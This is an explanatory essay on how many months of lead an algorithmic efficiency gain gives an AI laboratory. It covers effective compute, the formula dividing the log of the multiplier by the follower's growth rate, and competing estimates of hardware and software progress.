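# How many months of lead an algorithmic efficiency gain buys

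## Effective compute and what it means to be ahead

AI laboratories improve their models mainly by using more computation for training and by looking for methods that get a better model from the same amount. A laboratory that finds such a method before its rivals is ahead of them for a while. Researchers usually describe the size of the gain by how much less computation the new method needs to reach the same result, such as ten times less.

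A laboratory with a tenfold saving from better algorithms can train a given model for about a tenth of the price. This puts it closer to one year than ten ahead of its rivals, who soon make up the difference by buying more chips and finding methods of their own.

### Training compute and its logarithm

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that a language model's training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about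 6 × 10²² FLOP.

More compute gives better models, with steeply diminishing returns. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, model this with a power law, L = A × C^(−α), where C is training compute, L is the reducible part of the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen), and A and α are constants fitted to data. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP cuts L by the same fraction as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the later step takes ten times as much compute. Using the widely used Chinchilla scaling law from 2022, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a model needs roughly 90 times more compute to halve its error rate. At that rate, ten times more compute removes only about 30% of the errors.

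Equal steps in capability thus come from equal ratios of compute, so researchers plot capability against the logarithm of compute. On that axis every factor of ten has the same width, and a suitable measure of capability rises in roughly a straight line. Scores on a single test bend away from the line at the ends, since no model can score below zero or above 100%. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted curves that flatten in this way to the best scores that models reached on six benchmarks, using about 7,000 saved versions of models. On four of the six, the curves for earlier models still fit later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, however, the best score reached with a given amount of compute kept rising.

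### A curve shifted to the left

Capability can be drawn as a line that rises with the logarithm of training compute. A better method shifts the whole line to the left, because each level of capability then takes less compute. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute saved at a given capability, and the vertical distance is the capability gained at a given amount of compute.

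The efficiency multiplier, k, is the factor by which the line moves. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls it a "compute multiplier" and imagines that a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method with a multiplier of 2 then reaches 40% for $5 million. A laboratory that spends $10 million reaches about 46%, because each factor of ten adds 20 points and doubling is about three tenths of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. With a multiplier of 10, the laboratory can reach 40% for $1 million or 60% for $10 million. According to Amodei, companies nearly always choose the better model over the cheaper one, and spend more on training after such a discovery.

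His curve is in dollars, so a cheaper chip shifts it as much as a better algorithm does. Effective compute separates the two effects. It is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data, and researchers measure that efficiency against a fixed older method. In a 2023 report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson writes that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A laboratory that runs 10²⁵ FLOP with a method ten times as efficient has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, because the old method would have needed that many operations to produce the same model. In a 2020 post on efficiency, OpenAI compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a unit of compute bought more in 2019 than in 2012.

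Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory whose method is ten times as efficient as its rival's, but which has a tenth of the chips, has the same effective compute. The efficiency multiplier measures a laboratory's advantage only over rivals with the same physical compute.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring k as a "compute-equivalent gain". Researchers first measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the new technique. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would have needed to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C. If the technique improves the score as much as using five times the training compute would have, k is 5.

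The estimated efficiency gain depends on when training counts as finished. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. But AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a factor of 30.

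The gain also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early technique for training a model on human instructions and preferences, gave a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and none for many other language tasks. A single k for a whole method is therefore an average that depends on which tasks are included.

The horizontal and vertical readings can also differ when a developer uses distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT for about 3% of its training compute. That is a multiplier above thirty on the horizontal reading, but it may be worth nothing at the frontier on the vertical reading, because a developer who has already trained the largest model has no larger one to learn from. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation,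 lists the same weakness in effective compute, which does not separate progress that reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities from progress that extends the frontier. The distinction hardly matters to a follower, which wants to reach the leader's old capabilities with less compute, but only a gain that also works at the largest scale counts in deciding who leads.

### A ratio, a difference in capability, a lead in time

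Suppose two laboratories have the same chips, and one has a method with a multiplier of 10 that works at full scale. There are three ways to say how far ahead that laboratory is.

The leading laboratory has 10 times as much effective compute as its rival. The gap between them is the logarithm of that ratio, here one order of magnitude. Further gains multiply the ratio and add to the gap, so another tenfold method would make the ratio 100 and the gap two orders of magnitude. The ratio is the simplest measure, and it requires no assumptions about what the compute is good for or what the rival does next.

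The same advantage looks modest when measured as a difference in capability. By the figures from Fogelson and colleagues above, if the follower's model makes errors on 10% of some set of tasks, the leader's makes them on about 7%. Whether this difference is large depends on the use and on the scale, and test points are a poor scale. Hernandez and Brown note that a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are five points. The first rise removes all but one in 500 errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

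Fogelson and colleagues generalize the point with an example of two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. Success cannot exceed 100%, so as all models improve, she will notice less difference between a model with a great deal of compute and one with less. The other wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks on its own, and he will keep noticing the difference. The gap in compute is the same for both engineers. Anyone who says that a laboratory's lead in capability is growing or shrinking has therefore chosen a measure, often without saying so.

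A lead can also be measured as the time the follower needs, at its own rate of growth, to reach the leader's present level. If the follower takes eleven months to multiply its effective compute by ten, a method that gives the leader a tenfold gain in effective compute is worth eleven months of lead.

The same discovery can be described as a tenfold gain in efficiency, three fewer errors per hundred tasks, or a lead of eleven months. A second tenfold gain raises the efficiency ratio to 100 and lowers the leader's error rate to about 5%, but it only doubles the lead, to 22 months. People who take "a hundred times more efficient" to mean that a rival is decades behind are mistaking a ratio for a length of time.

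Measuring a lead in time makes unfamiliar scales easier to understand. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one index of capability, on which the ten best models of the time were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best score on the index was rising by 0.55 units a year, so that spread was equal to about four months of progress.

Converting an efficiency gain into months of lead requires a rate of progress, and different writers use different rates. Epoch AI, summarising the work of Ho and colleagues, estimates that the discovery of the Chinchilla law was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. This estimate assumes that methods improve while chips stay the same. A rival that also bought more chips would catch up sooner, so the figure overstates the lead that a laboratory could have held by keeping the law to itself.

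A lead can also be estimated by looking back at older models. Amodei described DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, as close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older, and guessed that it was still about a factor of 2 behind them on the scaling curve. The 7 to 10 months is the gap between when the laboratories trained their models. The factor of 2 is an additional gap, so neither figure is a conversion of the other.

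### A few deep insights or many small ones

The choice of unit matters to an old disagreement about whether AI will advance in sudden jumps. Some people expect a few deep insights to drive progress, in which case a laboratory that finds one could pull far ahead before the others have time to react. Others expect progress to come from many small improvements spread over many laboratories, none of which would get far in front. Gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), a blog post on Davidson's report, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

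The efficiency multiplier gives the two camps a common unit for comparing "deep" and "small" advances. Without one, both can read the same history as support for their view. Amodei says that frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and once in a while of about 10. Because multipliers compound, a laboratory with about thirteen unshared improvements of 1.2 is as far ahead as a laboratory with a single improvement of 10, if the improvements really do stack.

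There is evidence both that efficiency gains come from many innovations and that they come mostly from a few. Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogues 36 innovations in the pre-training of two models, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the total efficiency gain it estimates, measured on a log scale, to two changes: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and data. These findings are compatible, since two items on a long list can outweigh the rest. But the catalogue counts innovations and estimates the compute needed to develop them, not how much each contributed. The 88% figure is a weak basis for a claim about the largest models, because the researchers extrapolated it from small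 experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

The common unit also assumes that the old method would have reached the new level with enough compute, since otherwise no multiplier exists. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only lower the amount. Someone who believes in deep insights can reply that the old methods would never have got there. Hernandez and Brown met a mild form of this problem when they considered scaling up a game-playing system from 2013 until it matched AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. They thought it could easily have needed at least 1,000 times more compute, and they warned that some such comparisons give an astronomical number without much meaning.

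If the old method could have reached the same capability with enough compute, the two camps can at least argue about the same two quantities: the multiplier and the rate at which effective compute grows without the insight. The lead is the logarithm of the multiplier divided by that growth rate.

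## From a multiplier to months

Suppose two laboratories have the same effective compute, E. One finds a method with an efficiency multiplier of k and starts using it the same day, so its effective compute jumps from E to k × E. The other does not have the method, but it keeps buying chips and making its usual improvements, so its effective compute grows by a factor of G each year.

After t years the follower has E × G^t, or equivalently E × e^(gt), where g = ln G is the continuous growth rate. The examples below use background growth of 12x a year as the reference case, 4x as the slow case and 50x as the fast case. At 12x a year, g is 2.48 and effective compute grows by about 23% a month.

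The follower reaches the leader's level at the jump after a time T, when

E × e^(gT) = k × E

E cancels, so the size of the two laboratories makes no difference as long as they start level. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives gT = ln k, and therefore

T = ln k / g = log k / log G

The last form works with logarithms in any base, because changing the base multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. For a tenfold gain at 12x growth, T is 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The follower's growth matches this result, with effective compute reaching 3.5 times its original level after six months, 6.4 times after nine and 9.8 times after eleven.

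The lead in years is the number of orders of magnitude in the gain divided by the number the follower adds each year, which is 1.08 at 12x annual growth. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy uses the same calculation to estimate how long AI will take to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He guesses that this requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute. In his simplest model, human investment alone adds half an order of magnitude a year, so it takes eight years.

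The follower's speed, g, is the sum of the growth rates of its physical compute and its efficiency, because the two quantities are multiplied together. If a follower quadruples its physical training compute and triples its efficiency every year, its G is 4 × 3 = 12 and its g is ln 4 + ln 3.

T is how far the follower lags behind the leader, not how long it takes to overtake. If both grow at 12x a year, the follower needs 11 months after the leader's tenfold gain to reach the level the leader had right after it. By then the leader has grown too, so the ratio between them is still ten, and the follower stays 11 months behind as long as nobody copies the method.

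### Why a hundredfold gain only doubles the lead

A hundredfold gain gives only twice the lead of a tenfold gain, because a follower growing exponentially takes as long to achieve its second tenfold increase as its first. More generally, squaring the multiplier doubles the lead, since ln(k²) = 2 ln k. The table shows the lead in months for several multipliers and growth rates.

| Efficiency multiplier (k) | Growth of 4x a year | Growth of 12x a year | Growth of 50x a year |
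|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 39.9 | 22.2 | 14.1 |

The first row also gives the doubling time of effective compute, since a twofold gain lasts until the follower's effective compute has doubled. Each further doubling of k adds the same number of months.

A 60-fold gain at 12x annual growth and a tenfold gain at 4x annual growth both give a lead of about 20 months, so the length of a laboratory's lead is not enough to work out how large its discovery was.

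Overestimating k by a factor of two adds 3.3 months to the estimated lead at 12x annual growth, whether the true multiplier is 5 or 500. An error in G changes every lead by the same percentage, so the error in months is largest when the gain is large. If growth is 6x a year instead of 12x, a twofold gain gives a lead of 4.6 months instead of 3.3, and a hundredfold gain gives 31 months instead of 22.

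### Laboratories with unequal compute

Few rivals have the same number of chips. If the leader has physical training compute C_L and the follower has C_F, the gap between them is the logarithm of the multiplier plus the logarithm of the ratio of their compute:

lead = (ln k + ln(C_L / C_F)) / g_F

Here g_F is the follower's growth rate. A follower with three times the leader's compute exactly cancels a threefold gain, because ln 3 + ln(1/3) = 0. If the gain is tenfold and annual growth is 12x, the same follower is 5.8 months behind, while a rival with the leader's compute would be 11 months behind. A follower with twenty times the leader's compute would be 3.3 months ahead despite the leader's tenfold gain.

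A rival can therefore offset an algorithmic gain by buying more compute. To cancel a threefold gain immediately, it has to triple its training compute on top of its usual growth. A rich rival may find this easier than discovering the method itself, but it then pays about three times as much as the leader for each model.

The formula for unequal compute also holds only if the two laboratories had equally good methods before the discovery. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the assumption of equal software quality across laboratories "clearly false". If the older methods differ, the formula should use the ratio of the laboratories' effective compute, measured without the new method.

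The leader and follower can also grow at different rates. If the leader grows at 12x a year and the follower at only 4x, a tenfold gain gives a lead of 20 months on the day of the jump. A year later, the follower needs 29 months to reach the leader's new level. A follower that grows faster than the leader catches up after ln k / (g_F − g_L) years, where g_L is the leader's growth rate. A follower growing at 50x a year against the leader's 12x starts 7 months behind but takes 19 months to catch up, because the leader keeps growing.

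### Growth that speeds up or slows down

Treating g as constant simplifies the calculation. If g changes from month to month, the lead is the time it takes for the follower's monthly growth to add up to ln k. In calculus notation, the lead is the time T at which the integral of g from 0 to T equals ln k.

If the follower's growth is 12x a year, a tenfold efficiency gain gives a lead of 11 months. If the growth rate doubles, the lead halves to 5.6 months. Doubling the rate means growth of 144x a year (12 × 12), because the follower then makes a year's progress in six months. Growth of 24x a year is only about 28% faster than 12x, and the lead is 8.7 months. If growth slows to 4x a year, the lead is 20 months.

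When the growth rate changes partway through, the effect on the lead depends on the size of the gain. Suppose growth runs at 12x a year for six months after the discovery and then drops to 4x. A twofold gain still lasts 3.3 months, because the follower catches up before the slowdown begins. A tenfold gain lasts 15 months and a hundredfold gain lasts 35. Squaring the multiplier from 10 to 100 therefore more than doubles the lead, so the doubling rule holds only while growth is steady.

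A slowdown in chip purchases may also slow the search for better methods. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the compute available for experiments determines how fast they find them. Ideas may also get harder to find as algorithms improve. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If a laboratory's compute for training and experiments grows at half its former rate, the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and effective compute eventually halve too.

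The link considerably changes the lead. Suppose growth of 12x a year consists of 4x from compute and 3x from efficiency. If the growth rate of compute halves and efficiency keeps growing at 3x, G falls to 2 × 3 = 6, and a tenfold gain gives a lead of 15 months. If efficiency slows as Whitfill and colleagues expect, the lead is 22 months. They also try a version in which human researchers contribute to progress and their numbers keep growing. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows overall progress by about 45%, which would put the lead at about 20 months.

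The timing of a slowdown's effect is less clear. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth with a half-life on the order of months. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an overview from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a lag of perhaps two to three years between slower compute scaling and slower AI progress. With a lag that long, a follower could make up a tenfold efficiency gain before the slowdown affected its own progress.

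Growth could also speed up if AI systems take over research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) measure this in *Takeoff Forecast* with a progress multiplier, which is how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI help equal one week with it. They guess a multiplier of 5 for an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best human coder, only faster and more cheaply. The multiplier applies only to software. With the same split of 4x and 3x, multiplying the growth rate of efficiency by five would shorten the lead that a tenfold gain buys to about four months, but only if the follower has such an AI. If only the leader has one, the follower still needs 11 months to reach the level the leader reached with the tenfold gain, and the leader moves further ahead in the meantime.

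### Years of progress as a unit

Forecasters often skip the multiplier and describe an advance as a number of "years of progress". The practice predates today's language models. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search through the history of technology for sudden jumps, each measured by the time the previous trend would have needed to produce it. In its example, a technology stands at 600 units and improves by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and since five years have passed, the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a bit over five years.

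The result depends on which trend one extends. Researchers at AI Impacts use their judgment to decide whether past progress was linear or exponential and where the current trend begins. After one sudden jump they keep the old trend. After two in a row they generally start a new, faster one, so a third jump of the same size counts for fewer years than the first.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, treats a tenfold rise in effective compute as one year of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Three years of progress therefore correspond to a 1,000-fold rise. Forethought also estimates that AI software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has automated AI research, which it restates as 6 to 16 years of progress.

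This is the formula for T with G set to 10, so a tenfold insight is worth exactly one year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* instead equates a year with about 15x, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. A tenfold gain is then worth ten months, compared with 11 in the reference case. The conventions differ more for larger gains. A millionfold gain is six years of progress under Forethought's convention and about five under Redwood Research's.

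Much of the confusion arises because "a year of progress" can mean overall progress or software progress alone. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. Its simulations hold compute constant, so matching three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. Under the same assumption, an insight that makes algorithms ten times as efficient equals one year of overall progress or two years of software progress. Only the one-year figure describes a lead over a rival that is also buying chips.

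A year of progress can also mean a year with growing inputs or one with fixed inputs. For Redwood Research, five years of progress means five more years in which compute and staff keep growing as they have been. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "human-only, software-only" years, in which a fixed number of people work with a fixed supply of hardware. Their median estimate for getting from the AI coder described above to an AI that matches the best human researchers is about four such years, but in their simulation AI help shortens this to 0.3 calendar years. Dividing ln k by g cannot give human-only years, because progress slows as people with fixed resources use up the easier ideas.

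"Years of progress" are easy to misread when the pace is already changing. In Redwood Research's example, AI systems go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best few researchers in one calendar year, while progress runs at three times its old speed. That step equals three years of progress at the old pace, so five more years of progress would cover 1.7 steps of the same size. Someone who counted the calendar year as one year of progress would expect five steps. A lead needs the same correction. Under Forethought's convention, a thousandfold gain is three years of progress, but a follower moving at three times the old pace makes it up in one calendar year.

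Some definitions of a year of progress do not mention compute. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, asked forecasters whether progress might become more than three times as fast. It illustrates this as each year bringing as much improvement as the roughly three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. The comparison is easy to picture, and it covers everything that changed in those years, including what effective compute misses. Turning it into a multiplier still requires deciding how much effective compute a year was worth.

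After a change of paradigm, the two kinds of measure would no longer correspond at all. Forethought writes that thirty years of progress in one year would require either efficiency gains of thirty orders of magnitude or a new approach that brings huge progress without much more effective compute. Its researchers think a new approach is more likely, but their model does not include one.

### What the formula takes for granted

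T is exact only if capability depends on effective compute alone, the multiplier is the same at every scale, the leader can use the method at full scale immediately, and nobody copies it.

Whitfill and colleagues write an AI's capability as Y = F(A × C), where Y is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and A × C is effective compute. The shape of F does not affect the lead in months if more effective compute always means more capability, because two laboratories with equal effective compute are then equally capable.

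How task length (Y) grows with effective compute matters for judging what the lead is useful for. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that Y rises roughly as effective compute to the power 0.45, so a tenfold gain makes the tasks about 2.8 times longer. They tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening among the largest models. They do not regard the test as decisive.

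When a multiplier differs between tasks, so does the lead. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had a gain of about tenfold on three science and mathematics tests. At growth of 12x a year, this is a lead of 11 months on those tests. The lead is zero on tasks where reasoning brings no improvement. If the old methods could never have reached the new level, the follower cannot reach it through ordinary growth.

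If the multiplier changes with scale, the lead depends on how much compute the laboratories use. A method that cuts compute by a factor of ten in small experiments but only by a factor of three in the largest training runs gives a lead of 5 months at the frontier rather than 11. If the multiplier instead rises from 10 to 20 as the leader scales up, the lead grows by 3.3 months without any further discovery.

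A delay in using the method shortens the lead only if the leader's progress slows in the meantime. If the leader keeps improving its old models at the usual rate while it prepares the new method, the ratio is still k when it switches over, and the full lead starts later. But if the leader's effective compute doesn't grow during four months of preparation, the follower has made up four of the 11 months by the time the new model appears. Davidson's model leaves out delays between developing and deploying AI, and he allowed for them afterwards by adjusting the results by eye.

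A laboratory may also use part of its gain to train faster. With a tenfold method, it could halve the length of a training run on the same chips, which halves the physical compute and leaves it with five times the follower's effective compute. That advantage in effective compute is then worth 7.8 months, although the model is also ready sooner. Forethought expects laboratories to make this trade when progress becomes very fast, because long training runs would otherwise slow them down.

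Copying has the most abrupt effect. If an equal rival obtains the method six months after the discovery and can use it at full scale at once, its effective compute jumps by the same factor k, and the lead drops from 11 months to zero. Without the method, the rival would have needed another five months of ordinary growth just to reach the level the leader had right after the discovery.

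## How fast effective compute grows without the insight

How many months of lead an insight gives depends on G, the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. Effective compute combines physical training compute with the efficiency of algorithms and data, and researchers often call growth in that efficiency software progress. In the reference case, physical compute grows 4.1x a year and software progress is 2.83x a year, so G is 11.6x, or about 12x. Researchers know the growth of physical compute fairly well, but their estimates of software progress range from barely above 1x a year to 50x or more.

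### Physical compute

The 4.1x figure comes from Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, which fits a trend to notable AI models released between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7x to 4.6x). Growth among the largest models matters more here than the average, because the rivals in question are large laboratories. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, growth slowed to 4.2x a year after about 2018. Among the ten largest language models, it has been about 5x a year since mid-2020. Epoch AI recommends 4x to 5x a year as a summary.

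The trend fits individual models reasonably well. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and growth of 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, which uses newer data, estimates growth at 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Using 5x instead of 4.1x raises G from 12x to 14x and shortens the lead from a tenfold gain by less than a month.

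Compute may not keep growing this fast. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. A laboratory can increase its training compute faster than this by putting a larger share of its chips into one run or by training for longer, but both have limits. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense. Without that lengthening, compute growth of 5x a year would be about 3.6x. If compute grew only 2.5x a year and software progress held at 2.83x, a tenfold gain would give a lead of 14 months.

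These trends also hold only if the follower can keep raising its budget. The cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5x a year, while the AI chip performance a dollar buys grows only about 1.5x. A follower with a fixed budget therefore has a G of only about 4.2x, close to the slow case, and needs 19 months to make up a tenfold gain.

### Estimating software progress

Nobody can observe the efficiency of a laboratory's methods directly, so researchers infer it from models whose training compute, performance and release date they know. They do this in two main ways.

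Ho and colleagues used a statistical model. They began with a scaling law in which a language model's loss depends on its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a model from a later year counts as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the growth rates of the two effective quantities.

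They fitted this equation to around 231 models from 2012 to 2023, after comparing about 90 versions of it. In the median estimate, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or grew 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). The reference case rounds the doubling time to 8 months, which gives 2.83x a year. If compute grows 4.1x a year, the uncertainty in the doubling time alone means a tenfold gain could buy a lead of 8.5 to 14 months.

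The estimate covers pre-training only, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

The other method needs less mathematics. Researchers pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* finds that the choice of level can change the estimated pace of software progress by around a factor of ten. Progress looks slower with an easy target, which an old method can reach with a little more compute, than with a hard one, which an old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach.

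Trends fitted to only a few models can also be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would give a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess is now 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The estimates he collected differ even when they use the same data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at 6x, 10x or 20x a year, depending on the method. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but doubts it is a coincidence that several approaches all found rapid progress. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model took about the same training compute and does far better on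 MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

Ho has doubts about his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but progress of 10x a year over the almost six years between them would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. He thinks better training data explains part of the gain. Another part may come from methods whose advantage grows with compute, so laboratories get more out of the same ideas as they scale up.

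Multiplying the newest figures, 5x for compute and 10x for software, gives the fast case of 50x a year.

### Training old and new methods side by side

In September 2026, researchers ran a controlled experiment, which avoids relying on whatever models laboratories happened to release. They used public model recipes (the network design, the training procedure and their settings) and collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of old and new recipes and data, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and data needed to reach the same score.

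At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 (1.51x a year), and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24x a year). Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 (1.57x a year). The combined gain can't be found by multiplying the separate ones, which would give a factor of 44.

With compute growing 5x a year, software progress of 1.57x gives a G of about 8, and a tenfold gain gives a lead of 13 months. But 1.57x is probably too low for a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 million times the largest budget in the experiment. Some newer techniques mainly keep very large training runs from breaking down, and they help little in small ones. The experiment also left out post-training, text written by paid experts and synthetic data, which is training text that AI models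 generate.

Scale could have the opposite effect for data. A small model has little spare capacity for useless text, so it gains a lot from careful filtering, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The result therefore can't safely be treated as a lower bound, but it is the cleanest measurement of the public part of software progress.

### Two objections to the older figures

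Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias their result in either direction. Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If those with the best methods also train on the most data, the estimate attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and understates software progress. If good methods instead let a laboratory use less data, the estimate overstates software progress.

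Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is stronger, but he has one piece of evidence for the second. β, the exponent on data in the equation above, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The formula for the rate of progress in data efficiency divides by β, so using a β that is a ninth of its true value makes progress look nine times too fast.

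The factor of nine divides the continuous growth rate, not the yearly multiple. If it applied to all software progress, it would reduce 2.83x a year to about 1.12x. With compute growing at 4.1x a year, G would then be 4.6x, and a tenfold gain would give a lead of 18 months.

In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when better methods were correlated with more data, and as 93% when they were correlated with less, with a correlation of magnitude 0.5 in both cases. He warns against taking the exact sizes seriously. He also calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that the objection is potentially devastating. But Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's own statistical estimate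 is also 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

A correction as large as nine looks excessive next to the controlled experiment, in which recipes alone improved by 1.24x a year, even at a very small scale. The researchers chose the methods themselves, so selection by laboratories could not distort the comparison.

The other objection is that the agreement between estimates is no evidence that any of them is right, because they measure different things. Byrnes (2026) argues this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* about three estimates: Ho and colleagues' halving of compute every eight months, Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3x a year.

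The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is about the cost of running a model, not of training it. Byrnes thinks this cost falls mainly because developers distil better large models into small ones. Amodei's figure may include engineering work that gets more out of the chips. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut utilisation from 60% to 40% of peak speed. If engineers bring it back to 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but the laboratory's physical compute already includes the extra operations, so also counting them as better algorithms would count them twice. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by only about 1.1x a year across 22 models, which fits Byrnes's view that much of this work keeps utilisation from falling.

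Byrnes accepts Ho and colleagues' calculation but thinks people misread it. Developers of language models moved to the transformer around 2018, and its advantage over older designs grows with compute. Even if nobody had improved the transformer afterwards, later, larger models would have looked more and more efficient compared with the older designs.

Byrnes roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This excludes better data, longer inputs and post-training. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 and takes about $73 of computing to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He splits this 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from engineering, 5x from learning algorithms and 8x from data. Only the last two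 count as software progress here, and together they give a 40-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

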